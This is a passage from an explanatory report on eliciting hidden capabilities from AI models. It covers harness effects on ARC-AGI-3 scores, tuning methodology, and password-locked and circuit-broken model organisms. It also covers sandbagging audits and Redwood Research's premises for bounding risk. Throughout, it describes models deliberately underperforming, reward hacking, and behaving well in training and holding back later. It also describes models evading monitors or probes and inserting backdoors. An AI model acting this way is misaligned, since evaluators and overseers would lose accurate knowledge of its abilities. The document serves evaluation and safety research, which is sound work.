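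The measure also leaves out the cost of running the model. *Scale or Reason* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size. A method can therefore save a lot of training and still be expensive to use often. The expense is a serious drawback for a company with a million customers, but it hardly matters to an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

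Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when enhancements are combined, so that a tenfold and a fivefold enhancement together would be worth less than 50 times more compute, but they had too little data to measure this. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast the gains grow over time as part of risk-assessment work for the organisation SaferAI. They concluded that the existing data are insufficient and recommended measuring performance directly on dangerous tasks. The survey by Davidson and colleagues is good evidence that inexpensive changes can improve a model substantially, but a developer can't use it to calculate how far a particular score will rise.

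### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on unpublished games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, with only their own notes as memory. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it. For Astra, these are the two settings that OpenAI had tried on Sol.

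| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

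The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses' scores ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter cost less at every setting, so a bigger budget can't explain the gain.

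More reasoning effort didn't always help either. With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model that can't reason in private puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps.

Both scores come from the same weights, so neither measures the weights alone. The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays when it has to decide what to write down and loses the rest of its thinking. That is a real skill, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Astra scored 99.9% with the memory settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. People who played the games for ARC Prize had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, so the adapter is closer to the human test in this respect.

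An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should use the higher score. The adapter preserves Astra's reasoning and supplies no knowledge of the games, so the solutions must have come from the model. Users with access to the model through OpenAI's API can turn on the same settings. A safety evaluation based on the 62.7% score would have underestimated what those users could get from the model.

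Other harnesses make it harder to attribute a score to the model. In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. In one maze game, it wrote a route finder and then added programs to deal with combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, although Astra wrote the game-specific programs itself. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, some harnesses contained ready-made programs that solved regular types of question. A high score with such a harness may reflect its builder's ability more than the model's.

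Even a harness with no knowledge of the task can add computation that the model lacks. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to reproduce on their own what a model achieves with a harness. Models of the same size always fell short, but larger models, longer reasoning and simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. The researchers' theoretical explanation depends on a widely believed but unproven assumption. If it holds, some search problems, such as determining whether one point in a graph can be reached from another, need more steps than a model can perform with only brief reasoning. A harness can supply those steps by carrying out the search. A capability claim about such a system should therefore name both the model and the harness.

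### How to run an elicitation experiment

Three guides describe how to look for a model's best performance, and they agree on most points. AISI's protocol is a checklist that its research teams share. METR (2024) wrote its guidelines with autonomous tasks in mind. The International Network's July 2026 document covers automatically scored tests and leaves tests of AI agents to other guides, though the Network notes that many of the same practices apply to agent tests.

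Evaluators first have to decide whose efforts to match. METR aims to measure the full capabilities that a plausible amount of enhancement would likely make accessible, because the people it worries about may fine-tune or prompt the model themselves. AISI distinguishes attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A lone amateur may only use a good prompt, while a well-funded group could run many copies of the model in a custom harness.

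The evaluator then divides the tasks into groups that don't overlap. As a starting point, the International Network suggests two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final test. The 300 programming problems from the earlier example could be split into groups of 5, 235 and 60. Nobody looks at the last 60 until the tuning is over. METR likewise separates a development suite from a test suite.

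If the model solves 70% of the sixty problems, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way. A test of this size can confirm a large improvement but not one of 3 points. The Network notes that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets is usually what matters, so an evaluator with thousands of items can hold back a larger share for the final test.

Researchers next measure a baseline, the score before any elicitation, which they need to calculate the elicitation gap. AISI also wants them to run a small pilot study and decide in advance how to analyse the results. The Network advises comparing the first results with the developer's published scores, because the company hosting a model may run a compressed or wrongly configured version. Otherwise, an evaluator could spend weeks improving prompts for a model that isn't working properly.

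Reading transcripts of the model's failures is often the most informative part of tuning. Suppose the baseline model fails 100 of the 235 tuning problems, and the evaluator finds that it gave its answer in the wrong format on 30, ran out of time on 20, refused on 10 and wrote a faulty program on 40. The first 60 failures may reveal little about its programming ability, and a clearer instruction, a longer time limit or a reworded request might remove them. The other 40 look more like real limits, though letting the model run and correct its programs might fix some of them. Sorting the failures this way shows which change to try next. The Network recommends keeping a record of every change, the reason for it and its effect.

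After tuning, the evaluator runs the baseline and the final set-up on the held-back problems and reports both results. The report should also state the staff time, the computing cost per task and the methods tried, including those that didn't help. Readers can use these negative results to judge how thorough the search was. AISI has its researchers share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

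Barnes, who leads METR, gives an example of how to specify elicitation effort, taken from test conditions that METR helped draft for Anthropic. The conditions include about $1,000 of computing per task, a good harness, and fine-tuning on a development set of similar tasks. A model passes a task if it succeeds in at least 10% of attempts. This low threshold makes sense for dangerous tasks because, at a 10% success rate, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

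### Tuning to the test

Choosing the best of fifty prompts can inflate a model's score substantially through luck. Suppose an evaluator tries them on 100 problems, and the model's true success rate is 40% with every prompt. If the fifty results are independent, the best prompt will score about 51% on average, then fall back to 40% on new problems. Testing on the held-back problems can reveal this drop, but if the evaluator dislikes the result and starts tuning again, those problems become another tuning set.

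Using separate tasks for tuning doesn't help much if they are a poor guide to the final ones. In ARC Prize's competition, entrants build systems to play its games. One successful entrant mentioned in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) said that results on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard position. One entry got its best score with all of its extra machinery switched off.

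General settings are less likely to have this problem than elaborate ones. The two settings OpenAI changed for Sol contain nothing specific to the games, and with the adapter they also worked for Astra on games ARC Prize had kept back. Trusting the score of a harness with a separate routine for each type of puzzle requires much more evidence from new puzzles.

### Unequal effort between models

The most widely shared comparison after Astra's launch was 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but the 99.9% also includes the benefit of better memory.

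Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 under ARC Prize's usual conditions, far below either of Astra's scores. But Strands Agents, which makes a commercial-grade harness, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 completed every level with its software. This is the company's own result, and it had an obvious interest in a high score. If the result holds up, the benchmark can no longer distinguish Opus 5 from Astra when each has a harness that suits it.

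Giving every model the same harness doesn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes it puts them at a disadvantage that a model trained differently might not have. Letting each developer choose the harness favours companies with more time and money. The Network's solution is to keep the scoring the same and standardise prompts and settings only as far as the test's purpose requires. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses on its leaderboard and labels them. An evaluator comparing the best performance of several models could also give each the same tuning budget, for example 40 hours of staff time and $10,000 of computing, and publish that budget.

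### Knowing when to stop

METR's approach includes a usable stopping rule. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, Barnes describes removing all the spurious failures on the development tasks before running the test tasks. Spurious failures, such as the formatting errors in the example above, don't reflect a real limit of the model. The evaluator stops when only real failures are left.

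The rule depends on telling the two kinds of failure apart. An evaluator who dismisses every failure as spurious will overestimate the model, but one who reads a confused transcript may mistake a fault in the harness for a lack of intelligence. Sol first gave OpenAI's researchers that impression when they watched it play ARC-AGI-3, because it spent a long time on every move and made little progress. This was because it had to work out the game again each time.

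An evaluator could instead stop when further changes bring little improvement, but gains from one type of method can shrink while another type would still raise the score substantially. With the Standard harness, raising Astra's effort from medium to high added 16 points, the next step added 4.5, and the last added 3.4. An evaluator who varied only the effort and stopped once a step added less than 5 points would have stopped at 59.3%. Changing the memory settings instead would have taken the score above 98%. A sensible rule therefore requires the evaluator to try every main type of method before stopping because gains are small, and limits time and money in case the gains continue.

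Even a good stopping rule ends only the evaluator's search, and other people can keep looking for ways to improve the model's performance after its release. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend treating the measured capability as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer, so that a developer introduces safeguards before the model reaches the level considered dangerous. The buffer would have to cover the improvements that people will find while the model is in use, which Eli and Joel could not forecast from the available data.

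## Elicitation by further training

An evaluator can try every sensible prompt and tool and still miss an ability, either because none of the prompts brings it out or because the model is sandbagging. Further training doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. The evaluator trains the model on examples of good answers, or rewards it for succeeding, and then tests it again.

### Learning from demonstrations

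Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers from an expert or another model. The training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on each demonstration:

loss = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the demonstrated answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to each one after seeing the task and the earlier tokens. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the demonstrated answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

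Training a model to imitate demonstrations is an unreliable way to bring out skill beyond the demonstrator's. Suppose a demonstrator gets 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions right. If the mistakes are random slips, the data will show the right answer to each type of question most of the time, and a model that always gives its most probable answer could score 100%. But if the demonstrator consistently misunderstands 30% of the material, the loss is lowest when the model repeats those misunderstandings. The model then scores 70%, even if it was capable of answering the other questions correctly before training.

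Real demonstrators make both sorts of mistake, so a model sometimes ends up better than its demonstrator, but the evaluator can't tell how much skill is still hidden. This problem grows as models improve, because there may be nobody who can write a demonstration as good as the model's best work.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score answers, but it doesn't need demonstrations of good answers. In a simple version called expert iteration, the model attempts many problems, a program keeps the best attempts, and the model trains on those before trying again. Because the model learns from its own successes, it isn't limited by a demonstrator's skill.

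However, the model has to succeed occasionally for this to work. Suppose that in each round it attempts 640 problems and trains on the best 64 answers:

- If it succeeds 10% of the time, it produces about 64 right answers, and nearly everything it trains on is correct.
- If it succeeds 1% of the time, it produces about six, and the program fills the other places with wrong answers. The share of right answers in the training data is still ten times their share among the attempts, so the model can improve from round to round.
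- If it succeeds 0.01% of the time, 94% of rounds contain no right answer at all, and the model trains on a random selection of its failures.

The method also depends on accurate scoring. If the checker accepts bad answers that look good, the model can learn to produce those instead, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Planting an ability in order to look for it

If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model's best is 60% or 90%. Researchers test elicitation methods on model organisms, which are models they have given a hidden ability. Because they know the full score, they can calculate how much of the hidden performance a method recovers. If a model organism scores 20% while hiding its ability, 80% at full strength and 65% after elicitation, the method has recovered 45 of the 60 hidden percentage points, or 75%.

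The most common kind of model used to test elicitation methods is a password-locked model, which imitates a weaker model unless its prompt contains a password. The people testing an elicitation method don't use the password, but researchers use it separately to measure what the model can really do.

### The first password-locked models

*Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models*, by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), introduced this approach. They count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, when the task is translating single French words, the prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

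They locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks, then fine-tuned them on good demonstrations without the password.

| Task | Problems | Source of demonstrations | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | GPT-4 | One demonstration often recovers most of the ability |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | GPT-4 | One demonstration often recovers most of the ability |
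| Explaining faults in programs | 3,726 | Reference explanations | Few demonstrations needed, but the full score is never reached |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Answer key | A few hundred demonstrations needed |

A worked solution is many tokens long, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this makes each worked solution more informative and harder to memorise.

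The result for explaining faults shows that the quality of the demonstrations can limit imitation. Fine-tuning on the reference explanations left the model short of its best, because the researchers had produced the full-strength model partly by rewarding good explanations, which made it better than a model that only copied the references. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from the full-strength model instead brought the score very close to full strength.

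Demonstrations from a weak model fell short more clearly. The researchers fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, a much weaker model that often makes mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B, perhaps because they couldn't copy all its errors, but often scored far below their full ability, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens conclusions from evaluations like Anthropic's early tests of Claude 3, which involved fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

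The researchers also tested whether demonstrations from one area unlock others. After 512 demonstrations from a single area of mathematics, the model did as well across all of mathematics as it did after 512 demonstrations from the whole subject. In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also restored the other, even when each had its own password. On MMLU, the result varied by subject. But demonstrations from an area they had never locked did little to restore the locked ones. An evaluator who trains a model on harmless tasks because the dangerous ones are too sensitive may therefore see no effect if the model was already doing its best on the harmless tasks.

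Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults, but less in mathematics. The locked models' mathematics imitated that of a 1-billion-parameter model, which gave hardly any right answers to reward. When the researchers instead locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning recovered none of the ability. Combining rewards with demonstrations of middling quality often reached a high score in fewer steps than rewards alone.

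### When nobody can check the answers properly

In these experiments, a program could check whether answers were correct. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at ICML, studies the case where the supervisor is weaker than the model and can't fully check its work. The researchers trained models to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together reliably restored the models' performance.

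According to the summary published by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, reinforcement learning without demonstrations almost always led to reward hacking, and training only on demonstrations from a much weaker supervisor didn't bring out full performance. One plausible reason why combining the two works is that imitation first gets the model to make a serious attempt, so reinforcement learning then has better answers to reward.

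The result depends on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. Otherwise, it could perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* adds that all the tasks were short and had a single step. In a long programming job, a model would have many more opportunities to underperform slightly, for instance by reading the wrong data file.

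### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Training costs more than prompting and requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, so evaluators want to know when they can do without it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering. They used ordinary password-locked models and a kind that is harder to unlock, made by circuit-breaking, training that disrupts the network's internal signals when the password is missing.

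On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the abilities of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models. Combining techniques seemed to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend that evaluators fine-tune whenever they can.

Activation steering modifies the network's internal state, which at each layer is a list of numbers, *h*. The evaluator records *h* while the model answers honestly and while it underperforms, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction *v*. The usual method then adds a multiple of *v* to *h*.

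Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed because of how it was done. They set the state's position along *v* to the value it has when the model is honest:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + t\*v

Subtracting (h·v)v removes the current position along *v*, and adding t\*v sets it to the honest value t\*. In one small Qwen model, the position was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Adding 40 would move the position only to 12, and setting it to zero, another common technique, would also leave it below the threshold.

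This method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance of eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, about the same as fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% on a third. In programming, it worked well on three coding models but recovered only 39% on a general-purpose one.

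The comparison with fine-tuning is not quite fair, because Le and colleagues found the honest value t\* by running the locked models with their passwords, which a real evaluator does not have. Without the passwords, recovery fell to about 28% on a test of hazardous knowledge. With a few unlocked examples from school science questions, they recovered about 90% on the same test. The method can therefore work well with a small amount of honest behaviour, but the evaluator still needs a way to obtain it.

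The circuit-broken models resisted elicitation more strongly. On a version that Le and colleagues built, steering recovered nothing and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On the released version, steering appeared to recover 89% when measured only by which answer letter the model favoured. But the model's written text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when only coherent answers were counted. An evaluator who records only the chosen letter could therefore overestimate how much usable ability was recovered.

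### The auditing game

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. Evaluators usually don't know whether a model is underperforming, and may want to find out. The UK's AISI tested whether auditors could tell, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless they received a password, and three were honest. Some models in both groups also had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four auditors had to work out which models were underperforming.

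In the first phase, the auditors had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be underperforming.

| Model | Actual behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
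| Oak | Underperforms on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

For a judgment to count as correct under the game's rules, the auditors had to put the probability that a model was underperforming at 90% or more if it was, and at 50% or less if it was honest. They judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have averaged two and a half. After the first phase, they recommended deploying only Cedar. The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the auditors were probably less certain than the probabilities they gave.

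Prompting misled the auditors most. Some prompts raised the honest models' scores as much as Cedar's, including prompts with no obvious connection to the task. Reading transcripts didn't help with Cedar either, because its wrong answers looked like those of an ordinary weaker model. Yew was a small model that the other team had padded to look larger, and the auditors found its mistakes suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. Probes, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a network's internal signals, did point to Cedar. But they also reacted to the double negatives, and the auditors didn't rely on them.

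Training was much more effective. For each task, the auditors repeatedly trained the model being tested on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem. This always raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with its password. The auditors had no time to try this on hacking tasks, but when Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, Oak's score on them rose by about 35 points.

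The demonstration had to come from a task on which the model was underperforming. A science demonstration raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but demonstrations from other tasks hardly affected Oak, which underperformed only on hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that training on an area that was never locked does little for the locked ones. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore either model's performance, although it had worked in some earlier studies.

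### Why honest models look guilty

Training on one demonstration also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the auditors' honest comparison model, gained 10 points on a collection of reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, most models went from their ordinary level to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The training clearly taught the models this improvement.

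Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models on five tasks each and flags any model that gains at least 10 points on any task after training. Five of the models are sandbagging, and the rule catches all of them. An honest model has a 5% chance of gaining 10 points on each task. Its chance of doing so on at least one of the five is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

About 21 of the 95 honest models will therefore trigger the rule. Only five of the 26 flagged models are sandbagging, so about one accusation in five is correct. If raising the threshold to 20 points cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1% per task, only about five honest models will trigger the rule. But a model that hides 15 points of its ability may then go undetected.

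A 5% chance is a reasonable assumption. If a test has 100 questions and a model answers about half correctly, luck alone can produce a gain of 10 points up to 9% of the time, depending on how consistent the model's answers are. The auditors also tested each model at several stages of its training and used the stage with the largest gain, which favours lucky results. Repeating the test on new questions would remove most of the gains due to luck, but not real gains, such as those of an honest model that needed an example to understand the task.

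The size of a gain from training is also a poor guide to how much of a model's ability was hidden. Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, while training raised it by 35. The extra 22 points may come from new learning or from ability that the password didn't bring out.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing underperformance. A developer who trains every model on good demonstrations, and bases decisions on the scores after that training, doesn't need to know which models were deliberately underperforming. Knowing is still useful, because a model that deliberately underperforms on one test may behave deceptively elsewhere, whereas an honest model that was badly prompted raises no such concern.

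### Training only part of the network

One way to reduce false alarms is to make training less powerful, so that it can bring out what a model already has but hardly teach it anything new. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) try this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They extend Donoway and colleagues' distinction between eliciting and teaching to behaviours that any of the models could produce, such as flattering the user, and ask which models already tend to produce them in some hidden circumstance.

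They train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but let the program change only a randomly chosen fraction of the trainable parameters. Then they calculate

recovered share = behaviour with a fraction trained / behaviour with all trained

and compare the result with that of another model, or with that of an unrelated behaviour. If the model already has the behaviour, a small fraction should be enough to bring it out everywhere.

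The first test used five models that behaved badly only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. Each was paired with a model that lacked this hidden behaviour. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the paired models, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished them for all five behaviours. The fraction must be neither very small, which teaches neither model anything, nor large, which teaches both.

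The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. In a large search, other researchers had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run a program, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours.

This comparison has a weakness, because some behaviours may be easier to learn than others. A false claim to have run a program looks much like an ordinary answer, whereas developers train models specifically not to recommend drugs. The comparison between partner models avoids this problem, but in practice an evaluator rarely has an otherwise identical model that is known to be honest. Kane and colleagues also didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit. It is also unclear whether the method can distinguish hidden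 skills from newly learned ones, since a skill is harder to learn than a tone of voice.

### Adjusting selected attention heads

An evaluator can look for the parts of the network involved in the underperformance instead of choosing parameters at random. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, examine attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They gave four models the same 400 questions, once with an instruction to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly, and measured which heads' outputs varied together. Heads that had worked as a group were less closely connected when the model underperformed. The change was small, between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points on their measure of connectedness, but it appeared in all 16 combinations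 of model and grouping method.

The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. This recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of random heads, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. In a stronger version, they used correct demonstrations to train a few parameters attached to those heads. A Qwen model that had been told to underperform averaged 70% on MMLU after this training, compared with 64% after ordinary fine-tuning. The results also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of about 1 point instead of 19.

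The results differ for models with trained-in locks. The table shows the accuracy of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, which have base and chat versions.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
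| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Training the selected heads beats ordinary fine-tuning in three of the four columns. But on the password-locked models, putting five worked examples in the prompt works as well or better and requires no training. The new method clearly beats all the others only on the circuit-broken chat model.

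Ordinary fine-tuning does surprisingly badly here, given that it restored nearly everything in earlier experiments. The amount and type of data may explain this. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues compare set sizes including four and sixteen. Their demonstrations also came from MMLU, whereas the released models were locked on questions about hazardous knowledge, according to Le and colleagues. Evaluators should therefore not assume that a model lacks an ability because fine-tuning on a few examples from a neighbouring subject failed to produce it. They can also try worked examples in the prompt, which takes little extra effort.

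### Does planted underperformance resemble the real thing?

All the recovery rates come from models that researchers taught to underperform, usually with a fixed trigger. A model that started to underperform without anyone intending it might do so for other reasons and in other ways.

A hidden skill might be harder to elicit from a model that wasn't specifically trained in it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they had trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the skill unusually easy to elicit. They checked this in a small experiment with 18-million-parameter models that learned simple number operations. Unlocking the skill took two to four times as much data when the lock was part of training from the start as when it was added at the end. That is still a small amount of data, but these were toy models.

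Underperformance that researchers induce in a model can be so fragile that almost any training removes it. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports that training restored performance in models whose standing instructions told them to underperform, but it did so by making them worse at following standing instructions in general. That would not help against a model that underperforms for its own reasons. The researchers also tried training underperformance into the weights, but had trouble making it withstand even weak methods of removing it. The gains that Niyigaba and colleagues report for models told to underperform may partly have the same explanation.

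How researchers induce underperformance also affects how the network represents it. Le and colleagues compared models that underperformed because of a prompt, a password lock, or training that rewarded wrong answers in evaluations, and found a different internal direction for underperformance in each. Steering a password-locked model with the direction from a prompted one recovered almost no performance. So even perfect recovery on one type of model organism is weak evidence about another type, and weaker still about kinds of underperformance that nobody has built.

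Some newer model organisms come closer to real sandbagging. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers trained a model on invented documents from which it learned that evaluations have consequences and that high scores bring penalties. They then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions with a note saying that a high score would count as a sign that it could sabotage research. The model underperformed on 96% of the questions, up from 43% before this training. Its underperformance depends on what it believes about the test, as real sandbagging presumably would, although the researchers had to plant those beliefs.

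Unlike a password-locked model, a model that underperforms strategically could deliberately counteract elicitation. It might recognise training and perform well during it, then hold back again later, a case the weak-supervision study excludes by assumption. Or it might fail so consistently that reinforcement learning never finds a good answer to reward.

On the other hand, real sandbagging may be easier to notice. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without deliberating, so the models' written reasoning contained nothing incriminating. A present-day model would probably have to work out whether to underperform, on which questions and by how much, and an evaluator who reads its reasoning could catch it doing so. In a trial round of the auditing game, one model was trained on examples written under explicit instructions to underperform. It sometimes made obviously intentional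 errors, and the auditors caught it.

A failure on model organisms is therefore more informative than a success. If a method can't restore an ability that researchers know is there, an evaluator has good reason not to rely on it alone, but a method that restores everything may only have passed an easy test. Natural cases would make better tests, but Greenblatt and colleagues could point to only a few, such as older models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In these cases nobody knows the model's full score, so researchers can't calculate how much of the ability a method has recovered.

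## When a low score shows that a model lacks a capability

Unlike researchers who plant a hidden ability, a developer with a new model doesn't know its full score, only that the model failed a dangerous task even after elicitation. To conclude that the model can't do the task, the developer must argue that no hidden ability is left. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, breaks that argument into premises that people can check separately.

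### Limits on people and limits on the model

The essay distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One, called human-bounding elicitation, is to estimate an upper limit on what people could do with a model. The developer hires a red team, a group that plays the attacker, and argues that the team is at least as capable as the real attackers. As in the comparison of contractors with lone terrorists, this argument depends mainly on labour and skill.

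Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates an upper limit on what the model itself might do in use, where something could trigger behaviour that never appeared in the test. The developer therefore needs a stand-in for the model's worst behaviour. In one of the essay's examples, a company uses a model to write software and wants to know how many backdoors (hidden ways into a program) it might insert. A red team prompts the model to insert backdoors despite monitoring, and researchers use the results to estimate how many it could insert over the whole period of use.

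A developer can rule out deliberate failure and still underestimate a model, because an outsider with a better harness may raise its score by 20 points. Skilled elicitation doesn't rule out deliberate failure either, since even the most skilled red team may get a low score from a model that fails on purpose.

Both limits apply to a fixed model in a fixed setting, so the essay recommends that developers repeat their evaluations as prompts and harnesses improve. This works as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond to a bad result.

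### The argument

The rest of the essay concerns a model that might hold back. When the developer uses fine-tuning to prevent this, the argument has four premises:

1. The test task represents the dangerous task.
2. If the model underperforms on the test, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
3. The training signal penalises that underperformance.
4. Training then removes it.

If all four premises are true and the model still fails, the developer can conclude that it lacks the ability. A developer who is 90% sure of each premise, assuming the earlier ones hold, can be only about 66% sure of all four. If a premise is false, the model may still lack the ability, but the low score is much weaker evidence that it does.

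### Does the test represent the danger?

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power station, so they build a substitute test. A model may fail the test and still be dangerous because it has another way to cause the same harm. For example, a model that fails to find an unknown flaw in a well-protected program might still break into a company by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

Evaluators usually respond by testing an easier step that every route to the harm requires. If the model can't do that step, it can't do the whole task. They then have to show that the step is necessary and that it is easier for models as well as for people. The claim about difficulty needs caution because, in METR's time-horizon results, the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to its difficulty for a model.

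### Does the model also hold back in training?

A model may underperform on only a few tasks. In the essay's example, a developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on the task about colluding with other models, that task has a 50% chance of being in the test set, in which case the model would not be trained on it. With 100 tasks, five of them about collusion, the chance that all five are in the test half is only about 3%, but evaluators seldom have that many dangerous tasks.

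Developers may also deliberately train on tasks that differ from the test tasks, so that training reveals a skill without teaching it. But this makes it easier for the model to hold back only on the test. In the auditing game, training on other tasks hardly affected the model that underperformed only on hacking.

Even when the training tasks are identical to the test tasks, a low score after supervised fine-tuning may not show that a model lacks the capability. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to continue text that somebody else wrote. A model that recognises its own writing could therefore imitate the demonstrations well during training and still hold back when it writes an answer itself. Developers could make this harder by splicing human passages into the model's own text at irregular points, or by using reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own answers.

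The best reply to the objection about selective underperformance is that if a model holds back on only a few tasks, its results there may look odd next to its other results. If it holds back on many, ordinary training will probably remove the habit, because developers work hard to improve weak areas. This reply is strong for skills such as programming, where people know roughly what to expect, but weak for unfamiliar skills, such as altering its own internal signals to fool a probe, because nobody knows what a normal score would be.

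### Does training penalise holding back?

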